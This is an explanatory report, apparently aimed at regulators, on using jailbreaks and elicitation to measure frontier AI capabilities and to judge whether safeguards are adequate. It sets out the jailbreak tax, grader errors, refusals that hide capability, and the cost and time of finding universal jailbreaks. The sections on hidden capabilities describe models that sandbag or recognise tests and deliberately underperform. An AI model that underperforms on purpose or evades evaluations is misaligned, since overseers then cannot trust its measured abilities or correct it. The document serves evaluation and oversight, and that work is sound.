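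They also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with its own safety training in place. They reworded math problems to mention things like bombs so that the model would refuse them. As a baseline, they also reworded the problems to mention unicorns and magic potions, since a model might do worse on a strangely worded problem even without a jailbreak.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

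**Jailbreak tax** = (original accuracy − accuracy through the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak is calculated only from the questions the model answered. A jailbreak that rarely works can therefore have a tax of zero, if the few answers it gets are as accurate as the model's usual ones.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the math problems. The most damaging jailbreak reduced its accuracy by 91%, to about 8.5%. A tester who saw only those answers would have thought the model could barely do school arithmetic. Other methods hardly reduced its accuracy. Directly reversing the instruction to refuse restored its full accuracy, so the model still had the ability and the damaging jailbreaks had suppressed it.

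Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time but lowered accuracy by as much as 26%. Even when a jailbreak always gets an answer, a regulator can't assume the answers are as good as the model can produce.

A regulator also cares about the tasks the model didn't answer, so it needs the formula in a slightly longer form:

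**Bypass score** = score with safeguards off × share of tasks answered × (1 − jailbreak tax)

Suppose the unprotected model solves 60 of 100 tasks. Through the jailbreak, it answers only 60 of the 100 and gets 30 of those right, or 50%. The tax is (60 − 50) ÷ 60, or about 17%, and the formula gives 60 × 0.6 × 0.83 = 30. Most of the loss came from blocked requests. If the model had answered all 100 tasks and got only 30 right, the tax would have been 50%, and a less damaging jailbreak might have recovered the other 30 correct answers. The calculation assumes that the answered tasks were about as hard as the blocked ones, which the regulator should check.

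Without a safeguards-off score, the regulator can't use a bypass score of 30 to work out how many tasks the model can solve. Even if the model answered everything during the bypass, it might be able to solve 35 tasks with safeguards off, if the bypass lowered its score by 14%, or 90, if the bypass lowered it by 67%.

### Whether the tax has shrunk

Jailbreaks lower newer models' scores much less on many tests. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty program or expert testers, and fewer came from academic papers. The researchers asked harmless biology and science questions, tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak, and kept the best score.

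The following table gives accuracy without a jailbreak, average accuracy across the jailbreaks, and the share of accuracy lost. Opus 4.6 ran at its highest reasoning setting.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 → 39.1 (39% lost) | 92.4 → 87.3 (6% lost) |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2 → 55.1 (33% lost) | 89.9 → 87.8 (2% lost) |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9 → 32.7 (32% lost) | 71.9 → 67.4 (6% lost) |
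| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 → 37.5 (30% lost) | 66.7 → 66.7 (none lost) |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6 → 39.7 (31% lost) | 97.0 → 73.2 (25% lost) |

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Without the cloning test, Opus 4.6's average loss would be about 3.5%. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under the strongest jailbreak in the set.

These losses are measured over every question, including any the model didn't answer, so they differ slightly from Nikolić and colleagues' tax. The two papers' results also differ on whether better models lose less. Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the largest generally lost about as much as the smaller ones. Their models were much weaker than Opus 4.6, which may explain the difference. But the jailbreaks tested were also largely different. The one that caused Llama's 91% loss was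 not among the 28, and it could still cause a large loss on a current model.

A moderate loss can make a model look like an older one. Opus 4.5 averaged 68.5% on GPQA Diamond when jailbroken, slightly below the 70.2% that Sonnet 4 scored without a jailbreak. A regulator that knew only the jailbroken score might conclude that Opus 4.5 is about as capable as Sonnet 4.

The performance losses from jailbreaks also seem to remain large on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 work as a research agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks. Its average score without a jailbreak was 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by 40% on average, but the least damaging reduced it by only 1.7% and the most damaging by 75.6%. The researchers had adapted these jailbreaks from ones made for single questions, and a determined attacker might adapt them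 better. Cyberattacks tend to be long tasks too, so a jailbroken model's low score on a simulated attack is weak evidence that the model can't carry one out.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe. This is sensible, because a developer should plan for an attacker whose jailbreak doesn't reduce the model's capability at all. A regulator who gets a low capability score from a jailbroken model has to allow for the possibility that its own jailbreak greatly reduced the model's capability. The evidence also comes from a single family of models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

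### When a bypass makes a model look too capable

The floor argument assumes that the model did the task, did it correctly and did it largely by itself. Testers can be wrong about each of these.

A fluent answer may be useless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models. One method succeeded in 96.0% of cases when they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but in only 2.7% when a second model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. On one model, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed for this method merely restated the request.

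Even a convincing answer can be wrong. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, content the model had made up. Some later graders therefore check for accuracy. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) replaced StrongREJECT's "convincing" rating with one for correctness, whose top mark means someone following the answer would almost certainly succeed. The grader in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) compares each answer with a reference.

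Automated graders still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. On a set of 330 answers that contained no outright refusals, the best grader wrongly passed 3.9% of the failed answers. About a third of the answers that another grader passed were failures according to the human labels. Where possible, a regulator should use tasks that need no such judgment. It can run exploit code against a test system or set biology questions with known answers. Otherwise, it should have experts grade a sample of the answers without knowing which model or condition produced them.

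The tester may have supplied the hard part of the answer. In a long exchange, a security specialist can correct the model's mistakes or suggest a step it missed, perhaps without noticing. The result then shows what the specialist and the model can do together. JailbreakRadar, one of the graders Mu tested, passes an answer only if it adds something substantial to what was in the prompt. A regulator can apply the same rule to its transcripts by marking everything its testers contributed and grading what remains. It can also ask a specialist to attempt the task without the model, and give the jailbreak to someone with less expertise.

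A poor result from that last test may understate what the model can do, because novices often don't get the best out of a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The regulator should therefore test the model alone before lowering its estimate of the model's capability.

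Many tries can turn a rare success into a high score. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in K tries is:

**Chance of success** = 1 − (1 − p)^K

In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1% chance of success per try becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 tries. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 100 times each. In their main test, with one try per request, no answer passed the usefulness check. With 100 tries, half the requests produced at least one answer that passed, or about 42% when one of the authors read the answers. A tester who used a jailbreak 100 times might have credited it with successes that repetition alone could produce.

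Trying many different jailbreaks has a similar effect. In Souly and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, the best single jailbreak averaged 0.74, but picking the best one for each question raised the average to 0.95.

This matters when a regulator compares its score with the developer's. A model that solves 20 tasks every time and another 40 one time in four will score about 30 on a single run. If the regulator allows ten tries per task, the same model will score about 58, only because of the extra tries. The developer's 30 was accurate for one try. The regulator should therefore ask for the developer's score with the same number of tries, or publish its own single-try score as well. To learn how much the jailbreak contributed, it should give the unmodified requests the same number of tries, as Nguyen and colleagues advise.

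Extra tries also give the grader more chances to pass a failed answer. If a grader wrongly passes only 3.9% of failed answers but marks 20 answers per task, and its errors are independent, it will credit a model that never succeeds with about 55% of the tasks.

Counting the best of many tries is fair if a real attacker could tell which one worked. Someone with exploit code can often run it to see whether it works, but someone with 20 laboratory protocols may have no easy way to tell which of them works, so a single-try score is closer to what that person would get.

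Finally, the output may be genuine but show no unusual capability. Soon after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have got past its safeguards and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already publicly available. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but a regulator can check both points.

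Anthropic's apps notify the user when a request has gone to the weaker model, so testers should record which model gave each answer. To check whether similar output is available elsewhere, they can give the same tasks to older public models and to people with a search engine. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models and consider whether the capabilities they unlock were already available.

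If an older public model solves 50 of the 55 tasks that a newer model solved after a bypass, the bypass has revealed little new danger. It still shows that the newer model can solve at least 55 tasks, so a developer that declared 30 underestimated its model, though the mistake may matter less than it first appeared.

### What an investigator can conclude

Once the result has passed these checks, the investigator compares it with the score the developer declared with safeguards off.

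If the bypass score exceeds the developer's estimate by more than chance would explain, the developer underestimated the model on that test. The regulator can conclude this without seeing a helpful-only version, and the true error is probably larger than the measured one. If the bypass score is below the threshold, the regulator has not shown that the model is dangerous, but it may have come close. With a threshold of 50 and a bypass score of 45, a jailbreak tax of only 10% would account for the difference, so the regulator has a strong reason to demand a test with safeguards off.

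A bypass score at or below the declared score is evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the capability estimate was right, as in the third invented case above. The regulator should leave that question open unless the task-by-task results include successes that never occurred in the developer's repeated runs.

If the bypass fails altogether, it sets no lower limit on capability, and the regulator has learned almost nothing about what the model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it, so tests of behavior set no upper limit unless the model cooperates. A model that keeps refusing is not cooperating. After a failed bypass,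 the regulator should record that it has no finding on capability and ask the developer for a helpful-only version.

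## When refusals hid the capability from the developer's own tests

A developer that tests only its finished model can mistake refusals for a lack of ability. The model declines the dangerous tasks, and the developer scores each refusal as a failure and publicly reports that the model can't do them. A jailbreak then shows that the refusals were weak and that the capability estimate had depended on them.

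The developer has claimed that the model lacks the dangerous capability, but its evidence supports only the claim that safeguards keep the model from using it. Even that support is weak, because nobody tried to get past the refusals.

Refusals can reduce a score to zero. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models with public weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model scored 0 on a test of long written answers about biological threats because it always refused. A version that OpenAI fine-tuned beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. OpenAI knew that refusals had caused the zero and published both results. If it had published only the zero, readers could easily have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

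### How refusals lower a score

Suppose again that a model counts as dangerous if it can solve 50 of 100 tasks. The developer runs its released model once on each task. The model solves 30, tries and fails 25, and refuses 45. The developer reports a score of 30.

Based on the log, the model's true score could be anywhere from 30, if it could have solved none of the refused tasks, to 75, if it could have solved them all. It would be above the threshold if it solved the refused tasks at the same rate as the ones it attempted, about 55%, but the refused tasks may be harder or easier than the rest.

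Now a regulator gets past the refusals and solves 55 tasks. It sorts them by what happened in the developer's test:

| Result in the developer's log | Tasks | Solved by the regulator with a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 30 | 27 |
| Refused | 45 | 26 |
| Tried and failed | 25 | 2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **55** |

With the bypass, the model completed 28 tasks beyond the 30 the developer had recorded, and it had previously refused 26 of those 28. Refusals therefore explain nearly all of the error the bypass uncovered. If most of the new successes had been in the bottom row, the regulator would have looked for another explanation, such as better tools or more attempts.

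To build this table, the regulator needs the developer's result for every task, plus the transcripts to check how the developer labeled each result. Outright refusals are easy to find, but answers that stay vague at the crucial step and agents that give up early without explaining why are harder to spot. The regulator should look for these in a sample of the ordinary failures, and check whether the model can do harmless tasks that need the same skills.

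When METR (2025) reviewed the methods of the gpt-oss study, one of its six most urgent recommendations was that OpenAI report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning and specify which failures were refusals and which showed a lack of capability. OpenAI then published results for a version it had trained only to stop refusing.

Testers can score a model on multiple-choice questions even when it would refuse to answer them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities the model gives to options A to D as the start of its reply, and counts the most likely option as its answer. This works only if testers can see those probabilities, and it measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a long task.

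### Why the error grows with the model

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, used this scoring to measure how much refusals conceal in models of different sizes. They combined two measurements:

**Effective dangerous capability** = accuracy on knowledge questions × share of dangerous requests answered

Two hypothetical models, one with 40% accuracy and the other with 80%, each answer 10% of dangerous requests. Multiplying accuracy by answer rate gives effective capabilities of 4% and 8%, so both look weak. If both answer 95% of requests once the refusals are gone, the figures become 38% and 76%. The refusals hid 34 percentage points in the weaker model and 68 in the stronger one.

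*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama 3 models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models answered more biosecurity questions correctly. The released versions tended to refuse dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards mostly complied, so the gap in effective capability between the two versions grew with model size.

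Some of this widening follows from the formula, because when models refuse about equally often, the more accurate one must have the larger gap. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that a model's answers to dangerous requests are as good as its answers to exam questions. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. Their "safeguards on" figure comes from requests made without a bypass, so the gap shows only how much an ordinary test would miss.

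If a developer kept using the same faulty test, its error would grow with each stronger model, while its reported scores would barely change.

### Tools, computing time and further training

A model that no longer refuses may still lack what it needs to do well. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared what eight companies reported about elicitation for their 2025 models with the requirement in the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reported using them "where relevant" without specifying which tests. The comparison lists tools, supporting software, prompt engineering and repeated attempts for Google DeepMind, but no helpful-only version. It lists nothing for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. A company may have done more than it reported, but a regulator has good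 reason to ask these companies first how they scored refusals.

OpenAI's gpt-oss study shows how much each kind of elicitation can add. To estimate the most harm a skilled attacker could do with the published weights, OpenAI removed the model's refusals, gave it a web browser and trained it further on biology or on hacking exercises.

The model's scores rose substantially on many biology tests, though it stayed below the expert baseline on finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a browser. Testing a helpful-only version without a browser would have shown only part of the improvement.

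In cybersecurity, the released model never refused the test tasks, so a regulator could not have blamed refusals for a low score. Further training improved its score on professional-level hacking exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. Other methods, including extra attempts at each step, added at most four percentage points. Without hints, the model solved none of the simulated network attacks. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches.

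The fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be under its "High" threshold in both areas. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High either, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

That conclusion applies to a model that is now old, and it was less firm than a measured maximum would be. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools basic, so a better-equipped attacker might elicit more capability. METR also noted that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders could see that the fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, but not how far either model was from the threshold for "High".

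### Models that hide what they can do

A helpful-only model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The log then contains wrong answers but no refusals. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is defined relative to the model's real capability, which the tester may not know. Researchers get around this by building models with hidden abilities they planted themselves.

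In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On programming and math problems, one good worked solution was often enough to recover most of it, and 512 solutions did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model less to learn from than a full solution.

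Training on one school subject often restored performance in others, even when each had its own password. But training on an unlocked subject did little to restore the locked ones. When a weak model wrote the training solutions, the locked models ended up better than the weak model but often well short of their real ability. If the testers had no good solutions and could only mark answers right or wrong, reinforcement learning usually worked, but it failed on math because the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

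These conditions were easy in one respect, because the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detection without that knowledge. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password, and a second team had to identify the sandbaggers. With 160 hours of work and no training allowed, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

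Training these models to stop refusing, as a developer would to make a helpful-only version, didn't raise their scores and lowered most of them. A single correct demonstration of the task fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models, though the team had time to try it on only one of them during the game. Some earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities by removing refusals, often with training data closer to the test, but a developer can't rely on this.

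Taylor and colleagues also found that the demonstration raised the scores of some honest models, in two cases by 10 percentage points. It was therefore much better at bringing out an ability than at proving that a model had been hiding one. In a dispute over a capability threshold, the regulator mostly needs to show that the model has the ability. It would need more evidence to accuse the developer of releasing a model that sandbags.

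Answer patterns can provide some of the missing evidence. A model that guessed on 100 four-option questions would get about 25 right, so one that gets only 10 right probably knows the correct answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this reasoning, which psychologists use to detect feigned memory loss, to small models told to do badly. The models mostly favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), for example, Llama 3 8B picked option E or F in 58% of its answers. A skew like that should make a regulator suspicious, but its absence proves little, because the hardest models to catch in Taylor and colleagues' study had learned to copy a real weaker model's answers.

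A regulator can also give the model the same harmless tasks twice, once without a note and once with one calling them a test of dangerous capabilities, as *Propensities Please* does. A clearly lower score with the note would suggest that the model does worse when it appears to be tested for dangerous capabilities.

In these studies, the people who planted the abilities also trained the models to hide them. Sandbagging that arose on its own might be easier or harder to undo. Both of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models also came from the same Llama model.

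### When a low score is reassuring

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, sets out what a developer would have to show before a low score could limit the estimated risk. If the testers are more skilled and better resourced than the people who might misuse the model, the testers' best score is a reasonable upper limit on what those people will achieve. The model might still do more for users who are more skilled or better resourced than the testers.

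The limit has to be retested as methods improve. A developer that keeps the weights private can repeat its tests and respond if scores rise. Once the weights are public, the developer can't take the model back, and no team of testers can try everything that others will later try with it.

The limit also fails if the model underperforms for testers but not for users. Of the two ways Redwood considers to prevent this, prompting a helpful-only model takes less work, and a developer can reuse that model for many tests. To rely on it, the developer lists the reasons the model might underperform and argues that helpful-only training would have removed them. This is plausible for a general reluctance to do harm, which would show up throughout training and be corrected. It is much less plausible for a model that sandbags only on a few important tests, because training might never include anything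 like them. The developer therefore needs separate evidence that such selective sandbagging is unlikely.

That evidence could show that the model can't work out how to sandbag, or that its scores fit the trend from earlier models and the pattern of its other abilities. Redwood thought models at the time were incapable of targeted sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues were less sure in late 2025, citing studies in which frontier models recognized tests and adjusted their performance to resemble weaker systems.

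The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. The developer then has to show that a model that underperforms in the test would also underperform in training, that training penalizes the underperformance, and that the penalty removes it. Redwood gives an example of how the first step can fail. A developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is one of the five used for testing, it never sandbags during training, so training doesn't penalize it.

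The second step fails when people can't demonstrate the task as well as the model could do it. Redwood notes that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did. Training such an agent to work like a person might make it worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't need human examples, but a model could avoid trying its best strategies, so training would never reward them. Redwood thinks people could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try.

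Fine-tuning on the task is the stronger method for most dangerous-capability tests, and Taylor and colleagues' results support that. But it costs more and lets the developer raise a new objection.

### Whether the training revealed an ability or taught one

Suppose a developer declares a score of 30. The regulator's helpful-only version solves 32 tasks, and 62 after fine-tuning. The developer replies that its estimate was right and that the regulator taught the model the other 30 tasks.

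The developer can't use this reply to dismiss anything the model did under a bypass, because a bypass doesn't change the weights. In the earlier example, the regulator solved 55 tasks without training the model. The developer could still object that the prompts supplied the answers. In Greenblatt and colleagues' example, asking a model to act as a professional translator is a fair test of whether it knows French, but giving it a French dictionary isn't.

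The reply also matters less if attackers could do the same training. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars of computing time, and it counted whatever that attacker could teach the model as part of the risk. If customers can't fine-tune a model, the developer has a stronger case, and the regulator needs evidence of what the model could do before the training.

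The amount of training is the first thing to check, because an existing ability usually takes very little to bring out. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. But Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that there is no agreed number of examples or training steps below which an ability must already have been present.

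The training log offers a finer measure. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from how surprised the model is by each correct answer just before training on it. If the model gave that answer a probability of one in four, the surprise is 2 bits. They then subtract the surprise that remains at the end:

**Information absorbed** = total surprise during the first pass through the examples − number of examples × average surprise on new examples after training

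Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and both start at 2 bits of surprise per answer and end at 0.2. The first drops to 0.2 after five examples, so it absorbs 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily and absorbs about 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits. Their starting and final scores are the same, but the first looks much more like a model that already had the ability. In experiments on several model families, *Bits That Count* found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level.

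The regulator should measure only the answers, because a model may use the first few examples to learn the required format. A small amount of training can also teach a narrow trick. After one demonstration of tic-tac-toe, most of Taylor and colleagues' models won nearly every game, but the opponent always played the same way, so the models only had to repeat the winning moves.

**Transfer to unseen tasks** helps to rule out such tricks. Deeb and Roger took models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to erase dangerous knowledge, and retrained them on 628 questions. They then tested the models on 157 other questions whose answers could not be guessed from the first set, just as knowing the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another. The models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. They could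 hardly have learned those answers from the training questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) recovered almost all of the lost performance by training on unrelated data. A developer that bases an inability claim on unlearning should expect a regulator to try both kinds of retraining.

Transfer is harder to interpret for skills than for facts, because practice on one hacking exercise can teach something useful for the next. One of Taylor and colleagues' honest models gained 10 points on a reasoning test after a single programming example. A lack of transfer doesn't prove that the training taught the ability either. One of the sandbagging models hid its skill on only one test, and training on other tests did not reveal it.

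The regulator can estimate how much the training teaches by giving the same training to a comparison model. This model should be similar to the disputed model in starting score and general ability, but the regulator should have good reason to think it lacks the disputed skill. Suppose the comparison model's score rises from 28 to 38. The disputed model's score rose by 30 points, so teaching might account for about 10 of them. The disputed model probably could have scored the other 20 before the training, which would put its original capability at around 52.

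This estimate is rough because a more capable model may learn more from the same examples, in which case teaching accounts for more than 10 points. The discrepancy can be large. In Taylor and colleagues' results, one sandbagging model gained 35 points from a single demonstration, although its password unlocked only 13. In the invented dispute, an estimate of 52 is also too close to the threshold of 50 to settle whether the model had crossed it before the training. The regulator can fairly say that the developer's 30 was probably too low, and that anyone able to fine-tune the model could get about 62.

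## Judging whether the safeguards were inadequate

If the regulator has established that the model is dangerous without its safeguards, the bypass shows that the safeguards failed at least once. One failure would show they were inadequate if the developer had promised they would never fail, but the leading developers promise less. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), wrote that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of the current type, and aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them.

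Government testing supports them. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI (the UK AI Security Institute) reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A regulator that treated any bypass as proof of inadequate safeguards would fail all of those systems and couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones. The regulator has to ask how much resistance to jailbreaks the developer owed and how much it delivered.

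### How much resistance the developer owed

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting the evidence or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.
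5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them.

The first step gives a regulator something to compare a bypass with. Suppose a developer required its safeguards to hold off a novice for a week. If a novice bypasses them in an afternoon, they fall short of that requirement, but a bypass that takes a specialist seven hours doesn't show this. If the developer never stated a requirement, the regulator can criticize that omission whatever the bypass shows.

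This standard lets a developer set itself an easy requirement. Comparing the developer with its competitors provides a partial check. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI built the Minimal Standard entirely from defenses that developers already use. A developer that falls short therefore can't argue that nobody knows how to do better, but meeting the Minimal Standard only shows that a developer has matched its competitors, and all of their safeguards may be too weak for what their models can now do.

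A third approach, Clymer and colleagues' method, is to estimate how many attackers would get past the safeguards and what damage they would do. Under this standard, a more dangerous model needs more resistance to attacks. This is the most sensible standard in principle, but it depends on guesses about how many people will try and how long they will persist. A regulator can't assume that developers already scale their safeguards to the danger. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into them.

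The same safeguards can meet one of these standards and fail another, and a legal phrase such as "sufficiently robust" doesn't specify which standard applies. A regulator should therefore say which one it is applying before it reports that a developer fell short.

### Breadth

Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow and universal ones. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that Anthropic considers probably harmless but blocks anyway, so that it is more likely to catch harmful requests that look similar. Anthropic calls this buffer a safety margin.

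A tester can therefore get past a classifier without reaching anything the developer was really trying to protect. To tell, the regulator needs to know what the developer meant to block and why. In July 2026 Anthropic published such a list for Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Block |
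| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A bypass that unlocks only the third row is weak evidence against the safeguards, but one that unlocks either of the first two rows shows that they failed at their stated purpose. The regulator should use a list that the developer wrote before the bypass, because the developer could otherwise move an embarrassing result into the third row afterwards.

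Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious misuse usually takes many steps. In the system card for GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would face steeply increasing work and get worse results. Even a reusable jailbreak has to be very reliable to last through a long attack. If it works on 95% of steps, it will get through 50 in a row only about 8% of the time. At 99%, that rises to about 61%. An attacker can retry a blocked step, but every block gives the developer another chance to notice.

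A narrow jailbreak can still be serious, because a single answer that reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software could do a lot of damage. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI prioritized reusable attacks but also tracked single-task failures that would enable an important step towards severe harm.

Testers also disagree about what "universal" means. FAR.AI applies the word to a technique that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A technique that worked on 60% of them would not count, though an attacker might find it very useful. UK AISI times how long its experts take to find a jailbreak that extracts prohibited information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would give it. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-5.6 started with a looser test, checking whether a technique produced prohibited output on several examples, before trying it on longer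 tasks. A developer's statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak means little unless the developer defines the term.

### Expert time and cost

UK AISI's best-known measure of safeguard strength is the time its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Its own reports, a talk by its researcher Xander Davies and later accounts of its tests give these figures:

| Reported | System and type of misuse | Time needed |
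|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A leading system, biology | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Another leading system, released six months later, biology | Over 7 hours |
| December 2025 | One model, biology | About 5 hours |
| December 2025 | The same model, other harmful content | About 10 minutes |
| Spring 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, cyberattacks | Often a few hours, in every round of testing |

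The first two rows come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and UK AISI's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, showed no second edition by late October 2026. The next two come from Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*. They show why a regulator can't apply a result from one kind of misuse to another, even on the same model. A developer may add monitoring only for biology and protect much less against other misuse. UK AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

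The rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours is weak evidence of a fortyfold improvement, because search times vary a lot by luck. Suppose a team is equally likely to succeed in any hour of work. A single 7-hour search is then consistent with an average search time of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. If a team searched two equally hard systems once each, the two times would still differ by a factor of 40 or more about 1 time in 20. The stronger evidence of improvement is that the testers used a publicly known weakness on the earlier system but had to invent a new jailbreak for the later one. A regulator that wants to rely on hours should have several teams work separately and report every team's time, including the teams that gave up.

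The testers' access matters too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let UK AISI read the exact wording of its policies and the reasoning of the model that checks for misuse, and see in real time how the classifiers labeled each request. Real attackers get none of this, so they would probably need longer than UK AISI did to find a jailbreak. Novices would need longer still, unless someone published a working technique.

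FAR.AI measures cost instead of time. It built a toolkit that automatically combines the components of known jailbreaks, and estimated what an attacker using it would spend to find a universal one. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested and $24 for one that worked on cyberattacks. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

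GPT-5.6 therefore looks strong on FAR.AI's measure and much less strong on UK AISI's, though both results were published in the same month. The results are consistent because FAR.AI simulated a low-effort attacker who recombines known methods, while UK AISI used specialists with inside information. FAR.AI warns that an expert could probably do better than its toolkit. On some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A regulator should use the measure that matches the attackers the developer said it could stop.

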